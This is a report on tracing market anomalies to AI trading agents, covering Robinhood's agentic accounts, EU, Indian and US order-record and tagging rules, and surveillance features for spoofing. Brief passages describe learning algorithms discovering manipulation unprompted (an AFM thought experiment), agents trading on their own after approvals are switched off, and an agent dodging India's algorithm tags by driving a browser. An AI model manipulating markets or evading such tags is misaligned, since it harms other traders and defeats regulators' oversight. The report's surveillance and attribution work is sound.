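# Tracing market anomalies to autonomous software agents

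## Automated trading and the five questions of attribution

Attribution, in a financial market, means establishing with a stated degree of confidence who or what produced an event. The event is usually an anomaly, which is a price move or pattern of orders that departs sharply from what a stated model of normal trading predicts. A share might lose a tenth of its value in a minute and then recover, or thousands of orders might appear and vanish before anyone can trade against them. Exchanges, brokers and regulators investigate such episodes. For decades the possible causes have included computer programs as well as people, and they now include AI agents. An AI agent is a system, in this report usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own sequence of actions. At least one large American broker lets customers give such a system money to trade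 with.

### How one order moves a price

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of unexecuted buy and sell orders arranged by price. A buy order in the book is a bid and a sell order is an offer. Suppose the book for a small company's shares looks like this:

| Shares bid for | Price | Shares on offer |
|---:|:---:|:---|
| | $10.03 | 600 |
| | $10.02 | 400 |
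| 300 | $10.00 | |
| 500 | $9.99 | |
| 400 | $9.95 | |
| 800 | $9.80 | |
| 1,000 | $9.20 | |

The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer, here two cents. Somebody now sends a market order to sell 1,500 shares, which means selling at once at whatever price is available. The exchange fills it from the highest bid downwards: 300 shares at $10.00, 500 at $9.99, 400 at $9.95 and the last 300 at $9.80. The seller receives about $9.94 a share on average, but the last recorded price is $9.80, 2% below the old best bid, and the spread has widened from two cents to 22.

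If the traders behind the bids at $9.99 and $9.95 cancel them a moment before the sell order arrives, the same 1,500-share order sells 300 shares at $10.00, 800 at $9.80 and 400 at $9.20, and the price falls 8%. The seller did the same thing in both cases, so an investigator who looks only for the biggest seller will name the same culprit in both, and will miss the cancellations that account for most of the 8% fall.

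### Fixed rules, learning and agents

A trading algorithm is a program that sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size. European law defines algorithmic trading in similar terms. This definition includes some very simple software. Many trading algorithms follow rules that a person wrote in advance, such as selling if the price drops below $9.50 or splitting a sale of 100,000 shares into equal pieces across the day. An investigator who has the code and the market data can usually rerun a fixed-rule program and see why it acted as it did.

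That gets harder with a learning algorithm. The developer may have specified only a reward, such as profit after costs, and left training to shape the algorithm's behaviour, so that nobody wrote the rule that produced a particular sale. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes a shift from fixed rules to adaptive models. In one of its scenarios, which is deliberately extreme and set ten years ahead, algorithms learn that certain sequences of actions move prices profitably, although nobody trained them to manipulate a market. The scenario is a thought experiment, not evidence that this has happened, but it shows why the developer's intentions may be a poor guide to what a learning algorithm is doing.

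AI agents add a different difficulty, because knowing which model was involved does not explain much by itself. An agent takes its goal in ordinary language, looks up information and uses other software to act. Its actions depend on the underlying model, the customer's instructions and whatever it has just read, so the same model may buy a share for one customer while selling it for another.

In practice the three kinds overlap. Robinhood, an American retail broker that opened its platform to AI agents in May 2026, suggests instructions that customers might give them in its *Agentic Trading overview*. One is to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls 2% or more in a day. An agent following this instruction does the job of a fixed-rule program a few lines long. Another is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, in which case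 the agent picks the shares itself. Both sets of orders could come from the same account over the same connection.

Automated trading is therefore not always autonomous. Trading is automated when no person submits each order by hand. It is autonomous to the extent that the system chooses what to do without a person specifying or approving the choice. The program that sells below $9.50 is fully automated but has almost no autonomy. An agent that selects a share and then waits for its owner to tap "approve" has considerable freedom to choose trades but none to execute them. Robinhood's newer, in-app agents require this approval by default, but the customer can turn the requirement off. Doing so lets the agent make the final decision on a trade, though the resulting order to buy 50 shares may look identical either way.

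### The five questions

"Who did it?" is too blunt a question for cases like these. It helps to break it into five:

1. Which account acted?
2. Who controlled that account at the time?
3. What kind of decision-maker chose the orders: a person, a fixed-rule program, a learning algorithm or an AI agent?
4. Did those orders cause the anomaly?
5. Who is responsible?

Suppose 1,500 shares were sold from the brokerage account of a dentist who had connected an AI agent to it. The broker can identify the account from its own records in minutes, but the market would receive an order with the same account, share, size and time in each of three cases. The dentist may have told the agent to sell the whole holding before lunch, the agent may have misread a headline and sold on its own initiative with approvals switched off, or a thief with the dentist's password may have typed the instruction.

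So knowing for certain whose account was used doesn't establish who controlled it, and ruling out the thief would still leave the dentist and the agent as candidates for the decision. The question of cause needs different evidence, namely the state of the order book and other participants' activity in it. A common approach is the but-for test, which is used to determine whether the event would still have happened without one participant's actions. Without the dentist's order the price would not have fallen, and without the two cancellations it would have fallen 2% rather than 8%. Both the sale and the cancellations pass the test for the larger fall, so the test alone is not enough to identify one of them as "the" cause.

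Responsibility can be the easiest of the five questions to answer, because a contract or regulation may assign it in advance. Robinhood tells customers on its help page that "all investment decisions are yours" and, in the same passage, that an agent may place trades without their confirmation. The quoted statement is wrong about who decided whenever the agent picks the trade itself, but it clearly allocates risk between broker and customer. AFM similarly holds firms fully accountable for their systems, however complex the technology. Rules like these let a dispute proceed without settling who made the decision. They are less useful to an exchange that wants to know whether the same misreading is about to produce sales from a thousand other accounts.

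### One order from customer to market

Robinhood's product shows where the relevant facts are held. The company launched Agentic Trading as a beta on 27 May, for shares only (Robinhood, 2026). *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) described it as the first major American retail brokerage to extend AI agent access to securities trading. The customer opens a dedicated account, funds it and connects a third-party agent, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents operate external software. The agent can trade only in the dedicated account, but it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

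Suppose the customer types an instruction to put $500 into whichever chip maker looks most oversold. The agent software passes this to a language model, which typically runs on the model provider's computers, and the model responds by requesting a tool. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools available in the beta. One fetches live quotes for up to 20 shares at a time, another simulates an order and returns any warnings, and others place or cancel orders. Each result goes back to the model, which chooses the next step. Several exchanges may pass between the model provider and the broker before any order is placed, and any recorded reasons for the trade are in those exchanges and the customer's original instruction.

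Once the agent places the order, it appears in the account's activity feed and in the customer's history. According to Robinhood's *Stock, ETF, and options order routing*, the company generally sends orders to market makers, trading firms that supply liquidity and execute customers' orders, rather than to exchanges. Robinhood Securities' *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026) shows that five of these firms received about 95% of customers' orders in S&P 500 shares in April 2026, with Virtu Americas taking 36% and Citadel Securities 27%. The agents arrived the following month, but their orders are presumably routed the same way. If so, an agent's trade may never enter an exchange's order book, or may enter it only through a market maker, and someone who starts from the exchange's data must go through at least two firms to reach the customer.

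The model provider is a further step away, and the broker has a limited view of it. In its launch disclosures, Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, and that data shared with an AI provider falls under that provider's terms. In the same announcement, Robinhood promises that support staff can review exactly what a customer asked an agent to do and compare it with what the agent did. This may not be possible in every case, because the customer typed the request into another company's software, and Robinhood does not explain there how it would obtain it.

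The in-app version should leave a better trail. Robinhood (2026) announced it on 29 September as Robinhood Agents, with a choice of models from several AI companies. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the pre-release terms for employees who tested an in-app agent, provides for the company to log and keep the prompts and the model's output, stored memory and actions. The testers also accepted full responsibility for any manipulative order pattern the agent produced, even if they had not intended it. If the public terms are similar, Robinhood will know much more about what its own agents were told than about what outside agents were told. Customers can still connect outside agents, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*.

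### How much trading agents do

The number of agentic accounts has grown quickly from zero. Customers had opened more than 70,000 by early July, The Information reported, equal to about a quarter of one percent of the customer base of 27.7 million. Most were experimenting. Some used the agent for research and placed few trades, and others set agents against each other to see which did better. By late September the company put the figure at over 150,000 customers, whose agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or around 200 times per customer. Checking a price counts as a use, so the total doesn't show how many trades resulted.

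The money in these accounts is a better measure of how far they could move a market. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on the company's 27 October results call that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts and that adoption was accelerating, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Robinhood held close to $400 billion in total, so the agentic accounts' share was roughly 0.06%. Divided among September's 150,000 customers, $250 million is less than $1,700 each. An account of that size will not move the share price of a large company, but it could move that of a very thinly traded one, and many accounts acting alike could do more.

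The most quoted figure on agentic AI in the finance industry is 52%, from Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Seers, reporting for Reuters in June, gave it as the share of finance firms "already using" agentic AI. The university's own summary, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), makes the weaker claim that 52% of firms are "already experimenting" with it.

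The 52% also depends on who was surveyed. According to Fintech News, the survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and covered 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. For the questions about particular uses of AI, FinTech Global's *FinTechs dominate customer-facing AI use cases* counts 203 fintech companies and 149 traditional institutions. A payments start-up testing an agent in customer service would count towards the 52%. Firms also mean different things by the word, and Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of adoption with some scepticism because agentic AI has no clear definition.

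People closer to trading describe a more modest use of autonomous AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the speech that Seers covered that trading firms mostly use it for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly. In November, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that nearly half of the capital-markets firms in one survey had generative AI in production. Producing text or code is very different from choosing trades, however, and the headline finding was that autonomy remained limited. The same month, institutional traders said in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while.

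Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, and the optimists have interests too. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) quotes Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics platform Nansen, as expecting trading through agents to be the norm by 2028. He was speaking at a cryptocurrency conference, and his forecast may fit cryptocurrency trading better than pension funds buying bonds.

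The survey and the traders do not really contradict each other, because the 52% covers every kind of work a finance firm does and the traders were talking about their own jobs. The traders' account is more useful for investigating an anomaly in late 2026. When a program has caused a sudden move in a large market dominated by institutions, the better first guess is still a conventional trading algorithm, and blaming an AI agent requires specific evidence of one. That first guess deserves much less confidence when the move is in a small stock popular with retail customers or in a crypto token.

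## Account records and algorithm tags on orders

Checking a first guess of this kind usually starts with the audit trail, the time-stamped record of each order from entry to change, cancellation or execution. Brokers and exchanges must keep these records by law, so they exist before anyone suspects a problem. They are strong evidence of which account acted and a reasonable lead on who controlled it. In some markets an order also carries an algorithm tag, a code which indicates that a program produced the order and sometimes which program. The tag can help identify what kind of decision-maker chose the order, which is harder to establish, but its usefulness for this depends heavily on the country.

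### European Union: who decided and who executed

Trading venues in the EU, such as stock exchanges, must keep a record of every order they receive, including orders that never trade. *Identification of the relevant parties*, an article of the EU's order-record rules in the version that Britain retained, lists the parties that the record must identify:

| Field | Party |
|:---:|:---|
| 1 | The member of the venue, often a bank or broker, that submitted the order |
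| 3 | The client for whom the member submitted it |
| 4 | The person or algorithm within the member responsible for the investment decision |
| 5 | The person or algorithm within the member responsible for executing the order |
| 6 | Any other member that routed the order on the submitting member's behalf |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) distinguishes investment-decision algorithms, which choose what to buy or sell, from execution algorithms, which handle the resulting orders. Field 4 identifies the first kind and field 5 the second. Suppose a bank's program decides to sell 100,000 of the bank's own shares in a steelmaker, and another program splits the sale into pieces. Field 5 identifies the program to examine if the price collapses because the pieces arrived too quickly, while field 4 identifies it if the bank should never have sold the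 shares at all.

Each field holds only one code, however many people and programs contributed. Similar fields appear in transaction reports, which cover completed trades and go to regulators. *RTS 22* (2015) is a draft standard for those reports from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market supervisors. It explains that regulators want to identify the people and algorithms that make investment decisions because they may be responsible for market abuse. Where several were involved in executing a trade, the firm decides which was "primarily responsible" and should do so consistently. The final version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), gives the same reason for identifying execution algorithms.

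This works well enough for a trader with one execution program, but less well when one system produces trading signals and another turns them into orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that some market participants use advanced AI, including generative AI, for the signals and a conventional algorithm for the orders, often with no human intervention. Such a firm could reasonably put the conventional algorithm's code in both fields. An investigator could then correctly identify the program that sent the order, but would see no evidence that an AI model had prompted it.

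Each firm also assigns its own codes, so two banks running the same vendor's software will normally report it under different codes, and nothing in the order data links those codes.

### What counts as one algorithm

Algorithm codes are comparable across firms only if the firms agree on which programs should have one. ESMA published its briefing in February 2026 partly because firms did not agree on this. The guidance is not binding, but it is the clearest statement of how European supervisors want firms to count their programs.

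ESMA interprets "algorithm" much as this report defined a trading algorithm earlier, but adds that the program must set the parameter "autonomously". The word requires less here than in the earlier contrast between automated and autonomous trading, since a program qualifies even if it only chooses when to send a trader's order.

If software fills in an order for 200 shares at €14.20, ESMA considers this algorithmic trading even if a trader must authorise it, because the software set the terms. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. So an AI agent that completes the order form for a trader to approve is engaged in algorithmic trading. If it recommends the same purchase in a chat window and the trader types in the order, it is not, even though the agent chose the share in both cases. The record of the second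 order will name a person, which is correct under the rules, and the investigator will have no reason to ask about an agent.

A strategy is a broader unit than an algorithm. ESMA defines it as the decision-making logic behind one or more algorithms that work autonomously towards a particular goal, such as market making. The strategy must produce observable trading behaviour, and supervisors must be able to distinguish it from other strategies.

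ESMA wanted a common definition because some firms treated trading in many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others could claim to have thousands. ESMA warns that without a common definition it is difficult to identify which strategy was responsible for disorderly or abusive trading, particularly when a firm runs several algorithms at once. If a firm has 40 programs trading the same bank's shares under one label, an investigator learns little from the label beyond which firm traded. If the firm has a separate label for every share on every exchange, one faulty piece of logic may appear under hundreds of labels, and an investigator may mistake a single fault for several unrelated ones.

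The definition suits conventional programs better than AI agents. A market-making program keeps the same objective from day to day, while an agent's objective comes from its latest instruction. If a fund gives one language model a new goal each trading day, it could defend counting that as one strategy or as about 250 a year. ESMA recommends that firms and supervisors recognise the use of AI in algorithmic trading, but notes that neither MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, nor the technical standard for algorithmic trading specifically addresses AI.

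The more promising evidence about AI is in the firm's own files. Firms must approve, time-stamp and record every material change to an algorithm. ESMA's examples of changes that may call for new tests include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider. A supervisor can compare these records with the time of a suspicious order to work out which version was running. One gap in this method, which ESMA identifies, is that small recalibrations can add up to a material change without anyone testing the result. The method also depends on the firm having treated the system as an algorithm.

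### India: a tag for every client program

India's rules start from the connection an order came through. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued a framework for retail investors' trading algorithms in February 2025. Brokers were slow to adapt their systems, and the start date slipped from August to October. SEBI (2025) then let brokers that were ready begin in October and required all brokers to follow the framework from 1 April 2026.

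Many brokers let customers send orders from their own software through an application programming interface (API). The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) counts every order that arrives through a client's API as algorithmic and requires it to carry a tag, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A customer who stays within 10 orders per second can use a standard tag. Faster programs need their own registration with the exchange, which issues an identifier for them. For orders from client APIs and brokers' retail algorithm apps, NSE prescribes a tag of twelve 4s followed by a 0, 2 or 4.

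The broker only needs to know how the order arrived. Nobody has to decide whether the software meets a definition, which is an advantage over the European approach. The exchange can also count orders itself, so it will soon catch a customer who claims to be under the limit while sending 50 orders a second.

Because the scheme is so simple, the standard tag covers very different cases. Orders from an AI agent will carry it, but so will orders from a ten-line script that buys the same fund every Friday. A customer who has built a private order screen and presses the "buy" button by hand will also get the tag, because the order goes through the API. AI agents will rarely exceed the threshold. Robinhood's figures imply about 200 tool uses per agent customer per day, and even if all of them were orders, the average would be about one every two minutes of the American trading day. Most retail agents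 in India would therefore share a tag with thousands of other programs.

NSE's rules on where software runs may help more. Algorithms from commercial providers must run on the broker's servers, and their orders must originate there. Customers who write their own software, whom the rules call "tech savvy" investors, can run it at home but must use a static (unchanging) IP address. This can help show who controlled the account, because an order from the customer's registered address is harder to blame on a thief with a stolen password, although a thief who had taken over the customer's computer would use the same address. The address identifies only the machine that sent the order, and an agent on that machine may be calling a language model in another country.

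Providers of black-box algorithms, whose logic customers cannot see, must also register as research analysts, maintain a detailed research report on each algorithm and confirm to the exchanges that they have done so. If such an algorithm trades abnormally, an investigator can compare its trades with a description written before the incident. An equivalent document is unlikely to exist for an agent that a customer connected themselves.

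### United States: the path of every order

American regulators have focused mostly on tracking orders from firm to firm. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders in American shares and listed options. It grew out of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 (Better Markets, *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, ordered the exchanges to build it, and they declared it complete in July 2024. It took in 154 trillion events that year.

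The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the database follows an order. Each firm that handles the order reports receiving it from a customer, routing it, changing it, cancelling it or executing it. Each report carries an identifier, and the central system links these identifiers in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain", then assigns the whole chain a single code. An investigator can then trace a suspicious trade back to the broker that first took the order. This helps with orders sent to a market maker instead of an exchange, as most of Robinhood's are, because the broker and the market maker must both report them.

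The database also assigns each customer a code, the CAT Customer ID. If one person uses accounts at three brokers, the code lets a regulator with a specific purpose gather all that person's orders. It does not reveal who the person is. The SEC removed that information in stages:

- In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers for individuals.
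- In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and years of birth of individuals in the United States.
- In January 2026 it made both changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete older customer data. It also extended the removal of names to foreigners, companies and authorised traders.

The loss of authorised traders' names matters most for attribution. An authorised trader is someone with permission to trade on an account, so the name was a direct lead on who controlled it. Regulators now have to ask the broker for the name.

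Regulators can request customer details from brokers through an older system called electronic blue sheets, named after the coloured forms it replaced. A broker's response includes the customer's name, address and taxpayer number, but it covers only completed trades. This is a problem in cases of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they execute. The CAT includes the cancelled orders but not the customer's name, so regulators can combine its records with the blue sheets or ask the broker directly. Removing personal data from the CAT has therefore made identification slower, but still possible.

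Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much weight one gives to the risk of a leak. The American Securities Association, an industry group, called the old database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that a lapse at the SEC involving sensitive data strengthened calls to remove retail investors' identifiers as well. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, the SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), lists the end of personal-data reporting among the achievements of his tenure. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asked the SEC in June not to dismantle the CAT any further. Dropping the customer codes would do far more damage than dropping the names did, because a regulator can still see without a name that one customer placed orders through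 three brokers, but might not realise this without the code.

Large traders have an additional identifier. Anyone with discretion over trades of at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register with the SEC and give their brokers the identifier they receive. Retail agents trade far less than this. At the average balance of under $1,700 calculated earlier, it would take more than 11,000 of Robinhood's agentic accounts, each trading its entire balance on the same day, to reach $20 million. Even then the rule would probably not apply, because it combines only accounts under one person's discretion, and customers whose agents use the same model still count as separate traders.

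On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT from the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, which now run it jointly. Randall reports that the plan would repeal Rule 613, the basis for the current arrangement. A new Rule 17a-26 would require exchanges and brokers to report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or a body it designates. Congress would fund the system, replacing industry fees. The main complaint about the CAT has been its cost. In 2016 the SEC estimated that it would cost about $56 million a year to run, but the 2025 budget was initially $248 million and the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

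Nasdaq, Citadel and the main securities industry association, among others, had already backed funding from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments on the proposal are open until 25 January 2027. It would change who runs and pays for the database much more than what an investigator can find in it. It would also make the main record of American share orders depend on Congress's willingness to fund it.

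Neither the chain of events nor the customer code identifies the program that chose an order. Records in American futures markets come closer to doing so. CME Group, which operates the largest of these markets, requires an operator ID on every order sent to its electronic platform. The ID identifies the person who entered the order or, if an automated system entered it, the person or team in charge of that system. A separate indicator marks the order as manual or automated. An investigator can therefore learn whom to contact and whether the firm reported the order as automated. The indicator has only two values, so it does not distinguish a spreadsheet macro from a language-model agent.

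### The same order in four records

Suppose a customer connects an outside AI agent to her broker's API and asks it to invest a small sum in a promising battery maker. The agent reads the news, picks a company and sends an order for 50 shares at a price of no more than 20. It must set a limit because NSE does not allow algorithms to send market orders. The customer has switched approvals off, so no person reviews the order. In the CME version of this example, the agent buys one futures contract.

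| Record | Account or person | Sign of automation | Sign of the AI agent |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| EU exchange | Broker as member, customer as client | Code for the broker's order router, if the router chose how to execute | Probably none |
| NSE, India | Customer's account at the broker | Standard tag for client programs | None beyond the shared tag |
| CAT, United States | Coded customer ID, linked from broker to execution | None in the customer code or chain of events | None |
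| CME, United States | Operator ID | "Automated" indicator | None beyond the indicator |

The European entry is the most likely to mislead. Field 4 is for a person or algorithm *within* the member, here the broker, that made the investment decision. This agent belongs to the customer and runs on another company's computers, so under the rule's wording it should not appear in that field. Field 5 may well contain the code for the broker's router. An investigator would then see an algorithm code on an order that an AI agent chose, but the code would identify the router.

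A small change in the business arrangement would alter the record. If the broker built the agent into its own app, the agent would arguably be part of the member and would need a code. If the broker was not a member of the exchange and passed the order to a bank that was, the exchange would record the bank as the member and the broker, rather than the customer, as the bank's client. The draft of the EU's transaction-reporting standard lets the broker pass the customer's identity to the bank for its report if the bank agrees, but the report covers only completed trades.

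In this example, the broker's account records might be more informative than any of the tags. Robinhood designed its product to confine outside agents to a dedicated account, so an order from that account is probably an agent's unless the customer also trades there by hand. If a broker let an agent share the customer's ordinary account, neither its account records nor any of the four systems would distinguish the agent's orders from the customer's.

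### Facts that only the firm can supply

None of these records shows whether a program learns. A European code may refer to a rule that someone wrote years ago or to a neural network that the firm retrained last night. To find out, a supervisor has to ask for documents describing the program. A bank may have thorough ones, but an individual trader may have none.

Order records also do not identify the underlying model. If ten brokers each have a hundred customers whose agents rely on the same language model, their orders have no code in common, so an exchange that learns of a fault in the model cannot search its order book for everyone affected. It could look for similar trading, but similar trades may come from people reading the same news. The model's provider might also update it between orders without the tag changing. Several groups have proposed identifiers specifically for AI agents,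 but order records do not yet carry them.

There is also the question of whether a declaration is true. Where an order passes between firms, the CAT receives a report from each side, and a missing or contradictory report can expose a mistake. An algorithm code has no such cross-check. Only the firm reports it, and the exchange cannot tell from the order itself that the firm chose the wrong one. Mistakes do not require dishonesty. ESMA is concerned that firms without a shared definition may report too few of their algorithms, especially when the algorithms are embedded in an outside provider's system. (The firm remains responsible for complying with the rules when it uses such a system, whoever wrote it.)

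Tags can also be very easy to evade. India's standard tag applies only to orders that come through an API or a retail algorithm app. An AI agent that controls a web browser can log in to the broker's ordinary website and click "buy" as its owner would. Unless the broker detects this, the order will presumably arrive without an algorithm tag. A missing tag is therefore much weaker evidence of a human trader than a tag is of software involvement.

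### Clocks, markets and borders

Establishing what caused an anomaly requires knowing the order of events, which is hard to reconstruct across firms if their clocks disagree. The SEC's November proposal would require most business clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, Legis1 reports. Clocks used only for manual order events could differ by up to one second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opened and during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years.

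Two compliant clocks could still disagree by 100 milliseconds, since one might be 50 fast and the other 50 slow. In the earlier example, two traders cancelled their bids just before a large sale and turned a 2% fall into one of 8%. If one broker's clock puts a cancellation at 30 milliseconds past ten o'clock and another broker's clock puts the sale at 90, the 60-millisecond gap is small enough that the sale may really have come first, and the cancellation could have been a reaction to it. The exchange's own record shows the true order if both reached the same exchange, but if they went to different places, these timestamps alone cannot establish it.

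A timestamp tolerance of 50 milliseconds is a bigger problem for tracing conventional high-speed programs than for tracing AI agents. An agent that consults a language model usually needs seconds to get from a headline to an order, so timestamps with this tolerance can show whether it could have read the headline first, provided the publisher's timestamp is reliable. They are far too coarse to show the sequence in which a dozen fast programs responded to the agent's order within a few milliseconds.

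Trading that spans several markets is harder to trace. The CAT tracks orders across all American share and options exchanges, but not futures. If a program sells stock-index futures at CME while buying the underlying shares in New York, the futures records will contain an operator ID and the CAT will contain a coded customer ID. Someone has to link the two, usually through the brokers.

In Europe a firm reports each completed trade once, to the regulator in its home country, which can pass the report to regulators in other countries. Order records stay with the trading venues. If a trader places orders on exchanges in Paris, Milan and Frankfurt and cancels them all before any are filled, there are no transaction reports to share, and investigators must obtain and combine records from all three exchanges.

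Identifiers for individual customers do not match across continents. A company can have a legal entity identifier, an international standard code that European reports already use for corporate clients, but an individual has no equivalent. The customer with the battery shares would appear in a European report under her name, date of birth and an identifier based on her nationality, and in the American database under a code that means nothing elsewhere. If she let the same agent trade through brokers on both continents, regulators would have to identify her separately in each place before they could discover that the orders came from one customer, let alone one agent.

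## How trade surveillance finds suspicious patterns

An investigator can look up an order in these records only after somebody has noticed it. Brokers, exchanges and regulators all carry out trade surveillance to find suspicious orders among millions of ordinary ones. A broker can check only its own customers' orders and an exchange only the orders it receives, while a regulator with a database such as the CAT can follow one customer across several exchanges.

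Nobody could search trading data for suspicious patterns by hand, because there is too much of it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokers' self-regulatory body, counts every order, change, cancellation and trade as a market event. FINRA once put the total at roughly 60 billion a day. By January 2022 it was over 200 billion, according to FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022), a podcast with two of the staff responsible. FINRA's *Technology* page gives a peak of 600 billion.

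### From messages to a case

The details vary between organisations, but the process usually runs like this:

1. Software replays the messages in time order to rebuild the order book as it stood at each moment.
2. It calculates features, which are numbers that summarise behaviour, such as how quickly an account cancels its orders.
3. It compares each feature with a baseline, meaning the usual value for that account, share or time of day.
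4. If the difference is large enough, it raises an alert.
5. An analyst looks at the alert alongside the news, the account's history and its trades in related products, then closes it or escalates it.
6. A broker or exchange that still has reasonable grounds for suspicion tells the authorities. In the EU and Britain it sends the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report, which can cover orders that never traded. American brokers file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury.
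7. The regulator decides whether to open an investigation, in which it can demand documents and question traders.

A regulator that finds the pattern itself can go straight from the analyst's review to an investigation.

### Three features, calculated

Three common features are enough to show how the second and third steps work:

- Order-to-trade ratio = orders entered ÷ trades executed
- Order-book imbalance = (shares bid − shares offered) ÷ (shares bid + shares offered)
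- Order lifetime = time of cancellation or execution − time of entry

The imbalance ranges from −1, when the book contains only sell orders, to +1, when it contains only buy orders. In the invented sequence below, other traders are bidding for 600 shares and offering to sell 600, and the best bid is $20.00. Account X then enters one small sell order and three large buy orders.

| Time (ms) | Event | Shares bid | Shares offered | Imbalance |
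|---:|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| | Before X arrives | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 0 | X offers 200 shares at $20.02 | 600 | 800 | −0.14 |
| 50 | X bids for 1,000 at $19.99 | 1,600 | 800 | 0.33 |
| 60 | X bids for 1,000 at $19.98 | 2,600 | 800 | 0.53 |
| 70 | X bids for 1,000 at $19.97 | 3,600 | 800 | 0.64 |
| 250 | Another trader buys X's 200 shares | 3,600 | 600 | 0.71 |
| 400 | X cancels all three bids | 600 | 600 | 0 |

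X entered four orders and made one trade, so its order-to-trade ratio is 4. Measured in shares, the ratio is 3,200 to 200, or 16. The three bids lasted 350, 340 and 330 milliseconds. The sell order, the only one that traded, lasted 250 milliseconds, so a short lifetime alone is not suspicious. The combination of events is more suspicious because the order book swung heavily towards buying, X sold into it, and the buying interest disappeared 150 milliseconds later.

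Whether this raises an alert depends on the baseline. A common measure is the number of standard deviations between a value and its average. If accounts like X average a share-based ratio of 2, with a standard deviation of 2, then 16 is seven standard deviations above normal. If X is a market maker whose ratio averages 20, with a standard deviation of 5, then 16 is slightly below normal and this feature raises no alert.

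The sequence could also be innocent, since a market maker that has just sold may cancel its bids to re-enter them at higher prices. An analyst would therefore check what X did in the next second, and whether large bids kept appearing before its sales and vanishing after them.

Even if the bids were big enough to mislead other traders, that would not prove intent either. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, estimated how much a spoofer could expect to gain from each order submitted in a cryptocurrency market over four days in December 2024, and found that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. An alert for every such order would flag almost a third of all large orders, whatever the traders intended.

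### Rules, past cases and unusual trading

The simplest alerts follow written rules. One rule might flag any account that cancels at least 90% of its orders on one side within a second of a trade on the other, provided that the cancelled orders are at least ten times the size of the trade. Account X meets every condition. The analyst can see why the alert fired, and an auditor can read the code to check that it matches the rule. But many honest traders also cancel quickly when prices are volatile, so a rule written for calm days will flag many of them. It may also miss forms of manipulation that its author didn't think of.

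Supervised models learn from examples that people have labelled as suspicious or normal. By January 2022, FINRA had moved most of its manipulation surveillance from rules to deep learning, which uses large neural networks. C.K. Chow, who led its data scientists, said on the FINRA podcast that the team turned trading data into charts. The idea was that if a person could tell from a chart why the trading deserved attention, an image-recognition model should be able to learn to do the same.

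The team had plenty of examples of some kinds of manipulation but few of others, so it searched for more or constructed them. It also had no rules to check the code against, and needed new ways to test whether a model worked and kept working. When FINRA switched the models from older data to the CAT, their output changed even though the conduct they were meant to detect had not, and the team had to adjust them. Retraining relied on analysts, who reviewed the alerts, discussed them with the data scientists and proposed examples to add or remove.

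Unsupervised models learn what trading normally looks like and flag departures from it. They need no labelled cases, which makes them attractive where confirmed manipulation is rare. But unusual trading is often innocent, as on the day of an election result or a profit warning. In *AIMM-X*, Neela (2026) applied a statistical screen of this type to 24 shares, using daily prices, volumes and estimates of public attention. It found 233 suspicious periods in 2024, about ten per share. Nobody knows how many involved manipulation, because there were no confirmed cases to compare them with, so Neela describes the method as "triage rather than accusation".

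The categories overlap in practice. A team may train a model without labels and then use a few known cases to decide how unusual a day must be to trigger an alert.

### A test with artificial spoofing

Judging a detector requires both its recall, the share of real cases that it flags, and its precision, the share of its alerts that are real cases. It is easy to improve either one by letting the other get worse. For example, a detector that flags everything has perfect recall but low precision.

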